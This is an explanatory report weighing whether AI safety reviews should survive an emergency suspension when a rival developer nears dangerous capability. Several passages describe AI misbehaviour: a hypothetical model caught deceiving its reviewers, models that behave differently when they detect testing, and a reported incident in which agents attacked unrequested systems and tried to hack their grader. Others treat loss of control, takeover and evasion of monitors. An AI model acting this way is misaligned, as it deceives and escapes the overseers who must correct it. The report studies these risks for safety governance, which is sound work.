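# Whether AI safety review should be exempt from suspension when a rival nears dangerous capability

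## Safety review, vetoes and what suspending them would mean

A safety review is an examination that an advanced AI system must pass before its developers train it further, use it internally or release it. Some researchers have proposed that several states or companies build the most advanced systems in a joint project, as partners who share the costs and have the power to veto major steps. If a rival developer outside the project came close to a dangerous capability, some partners would want to suspend the project's checks until the emergency had passed, so that the project could finish first.

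The dispute is over whether the rules should keep the safety review in force when the partners suspend everything else. Supporters of this exemption point out that a rival's progress does not make the project's own model safer. Opponents reply that the rival may be reckless or hostile, and that its success could do more harm than the flaw the reviewers were looking for. Which side is right depends largely on how hard it is to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend (alignment), how much a review adds to what the developers already know, and whether finishing first would stop the rival.

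### What a joint project would look like

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out one detailed design in its working note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. Companies would build the AGI under contract, and members would agree to stop training frontier (most capable) models for AI research outside the project.

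Votes would follow investment. The United States would hold 52 per cent, and since a simple majority settles most matters, it could settle most matters alone. Major decisions, which include deploying a model, would need two thirds of the votes and also the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block a deployment by itself. Any other founder would ordinarily need company, because it takes four of the nine to defeat the founders' condition. (The draft treaty at the end of the note leaves that condition out and counts only votes, which would make the smaller founders a good deal weaker.)

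Forethought adds two physical checks. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. Each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), which nobody could decrypt without two thirds of the founders. Both checks are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project, but the kill switches would also matter in an emergency because they would still work after a vote to suspend the rulebook.

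The draft treaty's safety provisions are brief. A "safe" model is one that the project has tested extensively to minimise the risk of loss of control, a catastrophe in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and nobody can stop it. The model must also be unable to help rogue actors with catastrophic plans, such as making new biological weapons. Development would follow a "responsible scaling policy", which ties each increase in capability to tests and safeguards and would need approval by two thirds of the votes. The draft has no emergency clause and does not specify what happens to the policy when a rival nears dangerous capability.

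Forethought does discuss the pressures that would make partners want such a clause. Pooling resources could give the project a longer lead over the next developer, and so the freedom to pause for a few months at a critical stage. But bureaucracy could also make the project fall behind. If slow committees had lost the project its lead, somebody would be likely to propose suspending them.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) bases its design on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite communications system. Intelsat's voting rules included something close to an emergency clause. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions,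 including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after sixty days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held that much, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them for good. This is a precedent for a veto that weakens with time, but the veto was a bargaining tool, not a safety check. Lowering the threshold made a launch easier to approve without affecting whether the rocket would work.

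No joint project of this kind seems to be under way at the end of 2026. The leading American developers are competing companies, and their agreements with one another concern safety controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies in democratic countries adopt common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, which would still be far less than building a system together.

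### What reviewers examine, and when they can stop work

A safety review can sensibly start with dangerous capabilities, since a model that cannot do much harm needs less checking in other respects. Reviewers test whether a model could, for instance, break into computer networks or help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

Reviewers next check alignment, because a model that is able to do harm might do it unasked. They look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which is gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task. This may be the hardest part of the review, because a model can sometimes tell that it is being tested. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, refers to joint work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of being tested affected how they behaved. A model may therefore pass because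 it is well aligned, or only because it recognised the test. The term "alignment difficulty" covers both how hard it is to align a system and how hard it is to check that it is aligned.

Security means protecting the model from theft and tampering. Under Forethought's draft treaty, even a state should not be able to steal the model through a cyberattack, and nobody should realistically be able to make it unsafe by altering it. The last subject of review is the safeguards around the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, monitors that watch what the model does, and staff who know how to respond when a monitor raises an alarm. Reviewers have to look at the organisation as well as the software, since a monitor gives little protection if it covers only half of the places where the model runs.

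The review leads to a judgement, which can take the form of a safety case. This is a written, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The use matters because evidence that would justify letting fifty engineers try a model on an isolated network may be far too little to justify a public release.

A safety review can stop work before further training, internal use or release. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before the public did. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model could start running without authorisation inside the company, or try to poison the training of its successor, long before anyone proposes to release it. Apollo's example is the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing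 AI models. As Amodei describes it, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their work. According to Apollo, tests on the final model could not have caught this because it happened much earlier in development.

The early stages matter even more in a race. Developers now use their models to help build the next ones, so a project that drops review of internal use may rely on a flawed model for its most sensitive work while the partners are still debating whether to release it.

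### A partner's veto and a reviewer's veto

In a joint project, a political veto is one that a partner uses for reasons unrelated to safety. One government might hold up a release because the contracts went to another country's firms, or because it expects the model to strengthen a neighbour's army. The veto protects the interests of the partner who holds it, and that partner will drop it in return for a large enough concession.

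Reviewers use a safety veto to report a problem that they have found in the model, or one that they have looked for and cannot rule out. Making concessions to the reviewers does not change whether the model has the problem.

That difference is why a rule might suspend political vetoes in an emergency but keep the safety veto. When a rival is close, haggling does more harm to every partner, and the project can later compensate those who lose out with money, contracts or a larger say in the next decision. It cannot compensate anyone for a loss of control, and news of the rival does not change the test results.

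Safety vetoes are harder to separate from political ones in practice. Under Forethought's design, a founder casts one vote on deployment, whatever its reasons, so there are no separate vetoes to treat differently. A partner that has lost its political veto has a strong incentive to present a commercial grievance as a safety concern, and a partner impatient to release can just as easily dismiss an awkward finding as political. A project that wanted to suspend one veto and keep the other would need reviewers who do not answer to the partners' delegations, and an agreed definition of what counts as a finding. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) offers a partial model from company practice. Its conditions include that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. The equivalent for a joint project would be reviewers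 whose pay and careers no single partner controls.

### Four months of review, three months of warning

This report uses one hypothetical case throughout. A joint project has trained a model more capable than any in use. Partway through the safety review, the reviewers have caught it behaving deceptively and cannot explain why. The behavior may be a harmless quirk of training, or the model may be hiding aims of its own. Finishing the review will take four months, but intelligence reports indicate that a rival could deploy a comparable system in three.

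The reviewers have found something that a dangerous model would show but a safe one might show too, and they need time to determine whether this model is dangerous. The three-month figure is also an estimate, and it describes what the rival could do, not what it will do. If the review takes four months and the rival needs three, releasing today would give the project a three-month lead, and completing the review would put it one month behind. Four months is plausible for such work. Apollo Research has assigned six people for four months to study whether models at OpenAI try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them.

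People tend to use "skipping the review" for several different responses the partners could make. Strictly, suspension means that the review requirement lapses for the length of the emergency. The reviewers stop work, or continue without the power to delay anything, and the partners are allowed to release the model even though nobody has found it safe.

When a review is shortened, it is still required, but some of the tests planned for the full review are dropped or compressed, perhaps to fit into ten weeks. The reviewers must still reach a judgement, but with less evidence.

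The partners could also run every test but lower the standard for passing. For example, they might pass a model that shows unexplained deception, which would previously have failed it, as long as monitors watch the model around the clock. Some AI companies have a related provision in their own policies, a competitor clause that lets them change their safeguards because of what other developers do.

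Or the partners could override the finding. The reviewers report that they cannot call the model safe, and the partners release it anyway.

Overriding a review, suspending it and lowering its standard leave different records. After an override, everybody knows what the reviewers thought and who decided to disregard it, and the engineers know which behaviour to watch for. A suspension may leave no finding. Lowering the standard is perhaps the easiest to hide, because the paperwork still records a pass. An exemption that forbids only suspension would still let impatient partners cut the review to a week, or redefine "safe enough", and claim that the review stayed in force throughout.

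### How review works at the end of 2026

Companies still review their own frontier models. What changed in the autumn of 2026 was mostly who else gets to look.

A new kind of reviewer, the embedded evaluator, is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea in September and compared it to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the staff. Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement that no standards yet exist for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. In October, six evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, began work at Anthropic. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs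 indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto what they publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their assignments are narrower. Transluce, for example, has six weeks on site to judge how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), agreed that it falls short of the promise but welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision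 to admit them voluntarily.

Alongside these arrangements stands the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The grand name is a little misleading: "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, note. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that each company should set up:

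1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who does the same from outside;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", while Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to possible future laws. In early December the companies accepted deadlines of 31 December 2026 for hiring their auditors and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards in place. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for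 finishing.

None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, gives the outside auditor the power to stop a model. The auditor reports, the board committee makes sure problems are fixed, and the company decides whether to train or release. Anthropic takes the same view of its embedded evaluators and holds that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. The reviewers in the imaginary case would have much more power, because they can hold up a release until they are satisfied.

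## The argument that a rival's progress does not make one's own model safer

Suppose that, in the imaginary case, some partners want to suspend the review and one partner wants to keep it. The partner who wants to keep it could argue like this:

1. A safety review measures a property of the project's own model, such as whether it deceives its developers.
2. The rival's progress does not change that property.
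3. Deploying an unsafe model creates a risk of its own.
4. So the rival's progress gives no reason to deploy the model.

The first two premises are very hard to dispute. What a model does depends on its weights, its instructions and the software around it, and a rival's progress changes none of these. There are two minor exceptions, but both are reasons to review more carefully. First, a safety case covers a stated use, and a rival can alter the conditions of use, for example by trying to break into the network where the model runs. Second, if the rival had built its model by the same methods and then lost control of it, the reviewers would have learned something about their own. In the imaginary case, the partners have learned only that the rival is close, which does not explain why their own model was deceptive.

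The third premise needs a small adjustment. The reviewers cannot yet call the model safe, but they do not know that it is unsafe. Deploying it therefore carries some probability of harm, say 20 per cent.

Even so, the conclusion does not follow, because the premises describe the model and the conclusion is about what to do with it. A chemotherapy drug is just as toxic to someone with a cold as to someone with cancer, yet a doctor would give it only to the cancer patient. To rule out the same reasoning about AI, the argument needs the further premise that what counts as safe enough does not depend on the alternatives.

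### Can a safety standard ignore the alternatives?

The drug example shows that the extra premise is false as a general rule. Supporters of the exemption might answer that releasing an AI system is a special case, because the cancer patient agrees to the treatment and bears the risk, whereas a project that releases a dangerous model endangers billions of people who had no say. That is a good reason for a strict standard, but not for ignoring the alternatives. The rival's model would endanger the same people, and they would presumably want somebody to compare the two.

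A better defence rests on how bad a loss of control could be. If losing control could end human life, the partners might set the acceptable chance of it so low that no plausible news about a rival would justify exceeding that limit. They would then apply the limit without considering the alternatives, having already weighed them when they set it.

Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the Manhattan Project, reportedly set a limit of this kind. In 1942 his colleague Edward Teller asked what the heat of an atomic explosion would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, and if the bomb made the air hot enough, each fusion might set off others until the whole atmosphere burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was alarmed enough to go and tell Compton, his superior.

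Hans Bethe, later the head of theory at Los Alamos, worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react. He told the story in a 1991 interview, which appears in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe found the reaction incredibly unlikely, and Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Emil Konopinski then did a more thorough calculation, which he wrote up with Teller and Cloyd Marvin in 1946, a year after the first test.

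The three physicists compared the rate at which hot nitrogen gains energy from fusion with the rate at which it loses energy as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. The fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. When the physicists were unsure of a figure, they chose the more dangerous one, and the losses were still higher at every temperature, by a factor of about 1.6 at the closest point. Reaching temperatures where the margin was that small would have taken a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, according to the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The physicists still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and they had few experiments to support it.

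Compton's limit comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who published an account of a conversation with him in 1959. In her version, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculation put it slightly lower. It would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis", he told her, than to risk the end of mankind. (Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.)

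Bethe rejected the number. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in the 1970s, and a new assessment at the Livermore weapons laboratory reached the same conclusion. He thought Buck had misunderstood Compton, who in any case had never seen the calculations. Bethe had been a little more guarded soon after the war. According to Time, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". According to Nautilus, many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. This casts some doubt on the interview, but it also suggests that much of the wording was Compton's own.

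So the limit may never have been a working rule, but it still illustrates what such a limit implies. Suppose that stopping the project would have made a Nazi victory certain. Someone who would stop at a three-in-a-million chance of ending the world must then regard that outcome as about 330,000 times worse than Nazi rule. If stopping would have raised the chance of a Nazi victory by only ten percentage points, the ratio falls to about 33,000. Either way, Compton's limit would have included a judgement about the alternative, made in advance and on very cautious terms.

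Supporters of the exemption can point to this episode, because the physicists checked the danger even though they believed they were racing Hitler. But the check hardly slowed their work. According to Nautilus, Compton and Oppenheimer pressed on with the bomb because of the German threat and had the risk calculated at the same time. They never had to choose between finishing the calculation and beating Germany. The episode also doesn't show what Compton would have done if the answer had been bad.

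The physicists also had a theory that could settle the question. The reviewers in the imaginary case cannot expect as clear an answer, because no equation gives the chance that a deceptive model is hiding aims of its own. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) recommends using this history for hints about dangers and strategies, since later technologies may develop quite differently. One hint is that the rival, Germany, had mostly given up on building a bomb by 1942, according to Inside Science.

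### Adding one risk to another

Supporters who concede that the alternatives matter can still make the weaker claim that the project's risk adds to the rival's. Let *p* be the chance that the project's model causes a catastrophe, and *q* the chance that the rival's does. Catastrophe is avoided only if neither model causes one, so if the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

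If *p* is 20 per cent and *q* is 30 per cent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe is 44 per cent. This is less than the sum of *p* and *q* because both models would fail in 6 per cent of cases, which the sum counts twice. Releasing the project's model therefore adds 14 percentage points to the 30 per cent risk that the world faced anyway.

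In general, the release raises the chance of a catastrophe by *p*(1 − *q*), where *p* is the chance that the project's model causes one and *q* is the chance that the rival's does. The project's own flaw therefore adds less risk when the rival is more dangerous, which is awkward for supporters of the exemption. If the rival's model had a 90 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and the project's had a 20 per cent chance, the release would add only two percentage points.

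The added risk also depends on how the two risks are related. The table uses the same 20 and 30 per cent, on the assumption that the rival deploys regardless of what the project does and, generously, that a project that waits for its full review adds no risk.

| How the risks are related | Chance of catastrophe if the project waits | Chance if it releases now |
|---|---|---|
| The risks are independent | 30% | 44% |
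| The two projects may share a flaw in their methods | 30% | 35% |
| The project's model fails only if the rival's does too | 30% | 30% |
| Only the most advanced system matters, and the project stays ahead | 30% | 20% |

The last row is the most favourable to release. If the most advanced system could contain or defeat all the others, only its own flaws would matter, and the project would be replacing a 30 per cent risk with a 20 per cent one. Much of the talk about winning an AI race relies on something like this, usually called a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead big enough for its holder to dominate the world.

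Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give several reasons to doubt that being first would bring such an advantage. AI may improve in many small steps, none of them decisive, so that a developer would have to be fifteen steps ahead instead of one. Competitors can also catch up by stealing the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where the top level would keep out the best-resourced state attackers. A state that feared defeat might also sabotage the leader's data centres.

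These points count heavily against a three-month lead. If the lead is not decisive, the rival's model arrives while the project's is running, and the world faces the risks of both. Even if only the leader's flaws mattered, the lead could change hands, and each new leader would bring a new chance of catastrophe.

Correlation is a more serious problem for the simple sum, because the project and its rival probably train their models in much the same way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a weakness of reinforcement learning, a central training method. Developers reward a model for behaving as they want, but they largely do not know why it behaves that way, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. If reinforcement learning tends to give models hidden aims, it could do so in both projects.

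The 35 per cent in the table comes from an invented example. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the shared methods have a deep flaw. If there is a flaw, the project's model has an 80 per cent chance of failing and the rival's has a 90 per cent chance. If there is no flaw, the chances are 5 and 15 per cent. In either case, the two failures are independent of each other. Each model's overall risk is the same as before, at 20 and 30 per cent, but the failures overlap more often. Releasing the project's model therefore adds five percentage points to the chance that at least one model fails, instead of fourteen.

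Correlation weakens the case for holding back, but it also makes the review more valuable. In the same example, proof that the project's model was dangerous would raise the estimated probability that the rival's model is dangerous from 30 to 75 per cent. The rival would want to know that, since it does not want to lose control of its own system either. The United States set a precedent for sharing safety information with a rival during the Cold War when, as Rendall and colleagues point out, it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A rival might well suspect a trick, so the project would need to show its evidence, and it will have better evidence if the reviewers finish their work.

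### The case against racing

The table assumes that the rival will deploy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that people who favour racing are too quick to assume this. They argue against the view that a state should, in its own interest, speed up its AI development to reach AGI before its competitors. For most of the argument, they grant that AGI is feasible soon and would bring a decisive advantage, but they still conclude that racing is a bad bet.

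Part of their case is that AI could lead to catastrophe in several ways, where a catastrophe means at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Misaligned AGI could take over, or people could use aligned AGI to dominate everyone else. A state that feared falling behind could start a preventive war. Repeated shocks could cause societies to break down, or people could hand power to AI systems little by little until they no longer controlled anything important. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard these as largely independent, so that somebody who dismisses one still has to worry about the others. (Their claim concerns different kinds of catastrophe. It is compatible with a strong correlation between the alignment failures of two developers.)

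This only partly supports the exemption. Racing makes several of these dangers worse, and a rushed release could easily frighten a rival into attacking. But a safety review examines a model and its safeguards, so completing it would neither reveal an approaching war nor prevent it.

Their discussion of safety research bears more directly on the question. They borrow a simple picture from Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk, in which a developer is safe as long as its systems stay within the range of capability it knows how to handle. Evaluations can show when it is about to leave that range, but the warning is of little use unless the developer can then stop. This is exactly the problem with a suspended review if the reviewers keep testing but cannot delay anything. The project would still pay for the tests and read the results, but it would have lost most of the reason to run them.

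Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, apply the case against racing to the United States and China. They argue that a country that races runs three risks, since it may be overtaken, provoke a war, or lose control of its own AI. Arms races have always carried the first two risks, but the third is new. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who dread losing might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control, and that several powers doing so would amount to "global Russian roulette". If five developers each independently took a 10 per cent risk, the overall chance of catastrophe would be 41 per cent, and each developer would be accepting a risk more than 30,000 times Compton's supposed limit.

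Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite lesson from the danger of misalignment. He argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead so that it could use some of that time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes too much, including that China would not attack first and that the American government would care enough about safety to use the lead this way. A simpler problem in the imaginary case is that the project would give up four months of safety work to gain a three-month lead. Aschenbrenner's plan makes more sense for a developer that is already ahead.

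Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least in public, and suggest that American talk of a race could provoke one. The project's partners should take seriously the possibility that their three-month figure is as wrong as wartime American beliefs about Germany's progress toward an atomic bomb.

But it might also be right. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign rough payoffs to racing and holding back, though only the order of the numbers is supposed to matter. In their final version, each side gets 5 if both hold back, which is the best outcome, and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. However, if the opponent is certain to race, a side gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, as the partners who want to suspend the review would say.

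Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum neither endorse nor reject that conclusion. They take no stand on what a state should do if its opponent is certain to race, because they consider that situation unrealistic. They argue that no state is bound to race, that one side's restraint makes the other less likely to race, and that states can also deter each other or negotiate. In a footnote, they add that human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. This would strengthen the case against racing, but they leave it out of the payoffs.

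This position is sensible for a government planning years ahead, but less useful to partners whose rival is three months from deployment. They can still try to persuade the rival to wait, since it has not yet made its decision, but it is too late to stop it from building the system. If persuasion fails, they have to weigh the danger of their own unfinished model against the harm the rival could do with its model, a comparison that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open.

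## The reply that a reckless rival's success could be worse

Partners who want to release now can accept most of the case for the exemption, but they object that it compares releasing the project's model with a world in which nobody releases anything, which isn't an option. If they wait, the rival could deploy first, and its system may be more likely to escape control than the project's, or may work perfectly and serve a hostile government. Moving first might prevent both outcomes, and a ten-week review would still catch the worst faults in the project's model. On this view, a partner who insists on the full review would be accepting the greater danger because someone else would have caused it.

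This reply has four premises:

1. The rival will finish if the project waits.
2. The rival's system would be more dangerous than the project's, or its success would be worse.
3. Finishing first would stop the rival from doing this harm.
4. A shortened review would keep the project's own risk below the rival's.

The reply works only if all four claims are true. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be 41 per cent sure that all four are true.

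### Will the rival finish if the project waits?

In the imaginary case, the first premise rests on an intelligence estimate, and the people who supply such estimates may have something to gain. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying about a Chinese AI race comes from the American technology industry. They liken it to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerated a foreign threat. A joint project would have the same problem if the contractors building its model also advised the partners on how close the rival was to dangerous capability.

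Partners can also protect their lead by slowing the rival down. In testimony to the US Senate, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Safety rules matter much less. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would change the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, while the United States started with ten times China's computing power. Partners with a lead that large could probably complete a four-month review and stay ahead, but the partners in the imaginary case no longer have one. A rival three months from deployment already has the chips it trained on, although it may need more to run its system at scale.

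The rival might also pause out of self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that ruins both. If both states think the catastrophe would be bad enough, each prefers to pause. If they fear defeat more, they race, and the temptation to race is strongest when they are almost level. Under some conditions, the leader pauses and the state behind races to overtake it. The imaginary rival is almost level, so the first premise is reasonable unless the partners can make the rival more afraid of its own system.

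### Losing control and being dominated

The second premise covers two very different harms. The rival could lose control of its system, or it could keep control and use the system to dominate everyone else.

Losing control of an AI system is about equally bad whichever developer does it. Roussel and colleagues call this a public cost because it threatens the developer and its rival alike, and they allow it to outweigh anything a state could gain by winning. Who builds the system matters for this harm only if one developer is more likely than the other to lose control.

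The rival may well be the more likely of the two to act recklessly. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns, and they warn that developers who ignore safety may finish first. They also describe the "unilateralist's curse", in which several developers judge separately whether a system is safe and the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody. A project that released a model its reviewers had caught behaving deceptively would be a strong candidate for the least cautious developer, though the partners will naturally assume it is the rival.

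*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a sentence from Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay that names both harms. Amodei wrote that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing. Even if those projects avoided the risks, he wrote, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. The rest of the essay makes the contrast in carefulness less clear, since Amodei says that incidents similar to the one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, but less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

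Domination, unlike loss of control, requires an AI system that works and obeys. The harder alignment is, the less likely any developer, including a hostile one, is to end up with such a system.

Suppose that the project and the rival are equally likely to lose control, and that the project's AI would do no harm if it worked. The rival's working AI would do some harm, depending on the rival's enmity, which ranges from 0 (its success would do no harm) to 1 (its success would be as bad as a catastrophe). The table uses an enmity of 0.4 and gives expected harm on the same scale.

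| Chance that the winner loses control | Expected harm if the project wins | Expected harm if the rival wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.04 |

Who wins matters a great deal if alignment is easy, but makes little difference if alignment is very hard, because both outcomes would then be dreadful. An optimist about alignment therefore has more reason to fear the rival's success and less reason to fear a hasty release. A pessimist who wants to suspend the review because the rival might rule the world is worrying about a less likely disaster than misaligned AI.

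The table oversimplifies obedience. Drones need reliable AI but not superintelligence, so a rival might win a war with systems too weak to escape anyone's control. Misalignment could also appear late. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the first AGI might avoid catastrophe and a more powerful successor might not, so a rival could dominate the world first and lose control of its AI later. Someone who is quite pessimistic about the most advanced systems can therefore still have reason to fear domination by a rival.

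### How bad would an authoritarian lead be?

The case for treating an authoritarian rival's success as a near-catastrophe is that it might be permanent. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critical essay, lists outcomes Amodei has warned about, including swarms of billions of armed drones and a "global totalitarian dictatorship" that can see everything anyone does. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*). Anthropic holds that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI because whoever leads can shape the rules that govern it.

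Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but complains that people assert the harm of a Chinese lead more than they demonstrate it. A country could lead in cyberattack, robotics or the use of AI in factories without leading in the others, and having a better model does not give it drones or people trained to maintain them. He thinks people who claim a Chinese lead would be harmful should specify what one side could do to the other, for how long, and whether the other side could counter it. Paul Triolo similarly writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that American policymakers fear China would gain "unspecified advantages" from reaching AGI first.

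In an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Sebastian Mallaby goes further and suggests that somewhat stronger Chinese AI might be stabilising, since the only country to drop atomic bombs did so while it had a monopoly on them. One war is weak evidence, and it suggests that a balance between rivals is safer than a monopoly, which would not reassure someone who expects the winner to have a monopoly.

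These objections don't settle how bad a rival's lead would be, but they show that the partners in the imaginary case should ask what the rival could do with its one-month lead that nobody could undo later. A cyberattack that disabled the members' defences might qualify, but a better score in mathematics would not.

Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI will obey. The charge is a little unfair, because Amodei's sentence mentions both possibilities. Still, anyone who takes the risk of losing control seriously has to give less weight to the possibility that China's AI will obey, as in the table.

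Amodei does not conclude that anyone should skip safety work. In his follow-up essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) insisted that authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he denied that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He wrote that he would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposes using the lead to take more care, and using export controls to preserve it. As Bauschard reads him, democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead. In the imaginary case, that limit would seem to allow three of the review's four months, but it does not settle what to do about the fourth.

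### What finishing first would have to achieve

Releasing a model does not by itself stop anyone from releasing another one three months later. To prevent harm, the project would have to turn its head start into some form of protection.

It could use the model for defence, for instance to find and repair weaknesses in computer networks before the rival's system can attack them. Amodei expects well-directed AI to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. But three months is a short time to repair a country's networks, and the partners would have to trust a model that had deceived its own reviewers with their defences and with deep access to their networks.

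The project could also use its lead to negotiate. Leopold Aschenbrenner hoped that an American lead would let Washington oversee an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues reply that the United States would have to intimidate China into accepting the regime, or else disarm China and overthrow its government, without unacceptable harm. A short lead gives even less leverage, because a rival that expects to have its own system within months has little reason to sign an agreement.

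A third possibility is to extend the lead by using the model to build a better one, and that one to build the next, faster than the rival can follow. This might turn a three-month lead into a decisive advantage. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that such an advantage requires somebody to stay in control of the leading systems, and that very rapid improvement makes this less likely. This approach would also let the suspect model help design its successors.

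Short leads raise another problem for the reply. If three months is enough for the project to secure itself, one month in the lead might be enough for the rival to do serious damage. If short leads achieve little, the rival's month is less frightening, but the project cannot prevent much with its three months either. The second case is especially troubling when the fear is loss of control, because the rival can lose control of its system without ever being in the lead.

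### How racing could defeat itself

Finishing first might even make matters worse. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to survive. They then describe three barriers the winner would face: war, loss of control, and the collapse of its own democracy.

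War comes first because, on these assumptions, a rival that expects to lose should see the leader's project as a threat to its existence. The rival could steal the model, as Soviet spies stole information from the Manhattan Project, or attack. Katzke and Futerman call this a dilemma for the leader, because the rival may keep pace if espionage is possible and may use force if it is not.

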